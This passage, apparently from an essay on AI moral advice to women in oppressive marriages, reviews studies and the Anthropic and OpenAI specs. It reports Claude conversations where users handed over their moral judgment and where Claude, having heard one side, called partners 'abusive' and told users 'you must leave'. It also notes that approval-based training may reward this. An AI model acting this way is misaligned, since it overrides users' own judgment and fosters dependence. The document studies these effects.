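The wife in a deep oppression case would score close to zero for inner conflict, because all her wants agree. If a system told her about women who eat with their husbands, she might feel torn, and the limit on conflict would count this against the system. Another limit is that she must not reject the result when she looks back, but she would judge it by whatever preferences she had by then. The result could pass this test whether the system had made her more or less obedient. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs. Her protection would have to come mostly from these, because they concern how the system changes her and not whether she is content afterwards.

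### What happens when people ask AI for moral advice

The largest study of how AI systems affect people's judgment is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, using other Claude models to screen and rate them so that nobody had to read private messages.

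One rating measured the risk that a conversation would distort the user's value judgments. A conversation scored "none" if Claude helped the user clarify her own values and offered several perspectives. It scored "moderate" if she regularly asked Claude to decide what was right or wrong, and "severe" if she systematically handed over her moral judgment, with statements like "I only trust your ethical guidance". More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels.

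Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and daily life had a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1 per cent of conversations about software.

In one group of severe cases, people repeatedly asked Claude about their romantic partners. Claude called the partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and gave instructions such as "you must leave". Users seldom pushed back, and some ended relationships based on these verdicts. Some of the partners may well have been abusive, but Claude had heard only one side and rarely asked what users themselves thought about love or commitment.

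Sharma and colleagues found no case in which Claude had demonstrably distorted someone's values. They could have detected one only if the user had expressed regret in the same conversation, and a person whose values have changed may have nothing to regret. Many users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude confirmed went on believing them. The researchers measured how much people delegated, which doesn't show that those people ended up with values that weren't their own. Users also rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favorably than average, so developers who train models on approval may be encouraging the problem.

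An AI system may shift people's priorities even when it gives no verdict. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice about real dilemmas, such as whether a young man should move out when his family relies on him to care for a disabled sibling. For one dilemma, 150 first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people think and never to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about their values.

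People who had talked to a model put more weight on personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who had only read, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 64th to 70th percentile. Most of the change came from caring more about achievement and power, and people didn't report caring much less about others. The effect had disappeared by the next dilemma, which they tackled without AI.

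The effect was temporary, and the participants were advising strangers. They also spent a few minutes longer on the task than those who only read, so extra thinking may explain some of the change. But people make decisions during such conversations. A woman wondering whether to put her husband first might resign from her church committee, or from her job, before the effect wore off.

van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, found models much more reluctant to tell people what to do. He gave four of them 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice and compared their replies with the most popular human ones. He then counted words about leaving as a share of all words about leaving or staying. The share was 58 per cent in the human replies and 20 to 40 per cent in the models'. Among 153 posts where the forum overwhelmingly favoured leaving, it was 87 per cent for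 humans and 34 to 57 per cent for the models.

One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top human reply was that she didn't need his permission to live her life and should make an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. That could be dangerous if her husband punishes her for raising the subject. The forum's advice is also flawed, because it assumes she has money and somewhere to go.

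These results don't contradict the study of Claude. Van Nuenen tested small, cheap models on single replies and used no Claude model for the advice, while Claude condemned partners in conversations of dozens or hundreds of messages. Counting words is also a crude measure, and Reddit users reward bluntness. Still, an AI adviser can evidently fail someone in opposite ways, by condemning a partner it has never met or by treating a partner's controlling behavior as a communication problem.

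Models also have moral leanings. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, from 0 to 4, and compared their answers with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. On average, the models were harsher than the public about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. In one scene about liberty, a man tells his fiancée that she must switch to his political party, and in one about authority, a girl takes the car after her father has forbidden it. For most companies, the larger and more capable models' ratings differed more from the public's than those of the smaller models.

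The models' disagreement with the public doesn't show that they were wrong, since the public could be. Kirgis tested models that have since been replaced and compared them with a single survey from one country. But if current models lean the same way, they will tend to admire a wife's obedience less than many of the people who ask about it do.

### A riskier judge than a human outsider, or a better one?

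A mistake in a widely used model affects people everywhere, whereas an aid worker with a mistaken theory about village wives can misjudge only the women she meets. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, the rates of severe cases that Sharma and colleagues found would mean that users hand over their moral judgment to it in 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

Human advisers also disagree with one another, so a woman who gets bad advice from her sister may get better advice from a friend. She may have less chance of that with AI, since models from three competing companies moved people in almost the same direction in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. But models do sometimes disagree. When van Nuenen had four models sort posts into 70 categories, all four agreed on only 17.8 per cent of the posts, and they often disagreed about whether a post described harm at all.

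A model also has to rely on what one person types. An aid worker who stays for dinner can see who eats what and who falls silent when the mother-in-law comes in. The model can't tell whether a husband is reading over his wife's shoulder or wrote the message himself. If the message describes him as cruel, the model can't tell whether he is cruel and his wife is frightened, or whether the writer is just angry with him that evening.

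An AI system has some advantages. It can explain to a woman anaemia, divorce law and the disagreements within her religion about what wives owe their husbands, which few aid workers could do. It doesn't get tired if she changes her mind five times. It won't gossip, and it has no family interest in arranging a marriage and no position in the household to protect. If nobody else checks her phone, she may tell it things she would never tell a neighbour.

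The company behind the AI system does have a stake, because it wants her to come back. The system's patience can also encourage dependence. Sharma and colleagues describe people who consulted Claude before almost everything they did, even to decide whether to shower or eat first. An aid worker would eventually have told them to decide for themselves, if only because her time is limited.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

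Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and also to care about their long-term well-being. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. Anthropic regards moralizing and paternalism as disrespectful. It accepts that people may rely on Claude, but wants them to do so only in ways they would endorse on reflection.

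In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the five values. The others include human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", and care, which includes following relevant social norms.

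The change may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* had already cited "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" as a reason for models to follow instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet the new version.

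Both companies lean towards letting people decide, which is wise because their systems know so little about users. But neither approach, as described here, settles how to treat a value that oppression has shaped. A wife who wholeheartedly accepts her role would endorse on reflection much of what harms her. The social norms relevant to her marriage may include the disputed custom. If she wants to obey her husband in everything, a model that faithfully helps her will leave her with fewer choices of her own.

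### A user who wants to be a more obedient wife

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot only that she wants to become a more obedient wife. She might be an engineer in Oslo who joined a strict church, a woman whose husband times her grocery trips, or someone who has been rude to her husband all week and heard the word "obedient" in a sermon.

The chatbot could comply and advise her on keeping quiet and deferring to her husband's decisions. This assumes that she means what she says and that obeying him is safe. For the engineer, both assumptions are probably true. She is deliberately training herself in a virtue, as Amal did in Cairo, and few people would question a novice nun who asked for the same help. Sharma and colleagues also allow that adults may choose to defer to someone without being disempowered. But the woman whose husband times her shopping would be learning to tolerate more of his control.

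The chatbot could instead tell her that she has internalized her oppression. It would be assuming that the value isn't hers and that it can tell this from one sentence, without having made any of the checks a human outsider should make first. If she is the engineer, she will be insulted and may stop listening. If she is afraid, she will learn that it isn't safe to be honest with the chatbot either.

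Developers could test a model for this habit by sending it the same request many times, replacing "obedient" with "assertive" in half the messages, and comparing how often it questions the woman's motives in each version. Some difference would be reasonable, because a wife who becomes more obedient gives her husband more power over her and may find a mistake harder to undo. That risk is a good reason to ask whether she is safe, but it isn't evidence that she is insincere.

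Asking questions assumes less about her, though it does assume that she can answer truthfully. Almost everyone would say yes to "Do you really want this?", and the question suggests that the right answer is no. The chatbot could more usefully ask what she means by obedience, what prompted the request, and what happens when she and her husband disagree. She might say that they bicker about money and she would like to stop, in which case obedience may not be the point. It would be much more important to learn that he gets angry and she would rather not say more. Questions aren't neutral either, as the shift in people's priorities after a supposedly non-directive conversation suggests, so it is better to ask only a few.

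The chatbot could also offer information, on the assumption that she lacks some facts and would want them. It might mention that members of her own faith disagree about what obedience requires, or describe the signs of a controlling relationship and say where to get confidential help. She can ignore this information, but the chatbot still chooses which facts to offer, and ten paragraphs about abuse would imply that she is being abused.

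The best reply would probably start with one or two questions and a sentence about where to find help. If her answers give no sign of danger, the chatbot should help her as willingly as it would help someone who wanted to be more assertive. If she later asks how to get by on less food so that her husband can have more, it can refuse to plan that diet because the diet would make her ill, whether or not the value behind it is her own. If she asks whether a wife ought to obey her husband, it can tell her that people disagree, give the strongest reasons on each side and leave her to weigh them.
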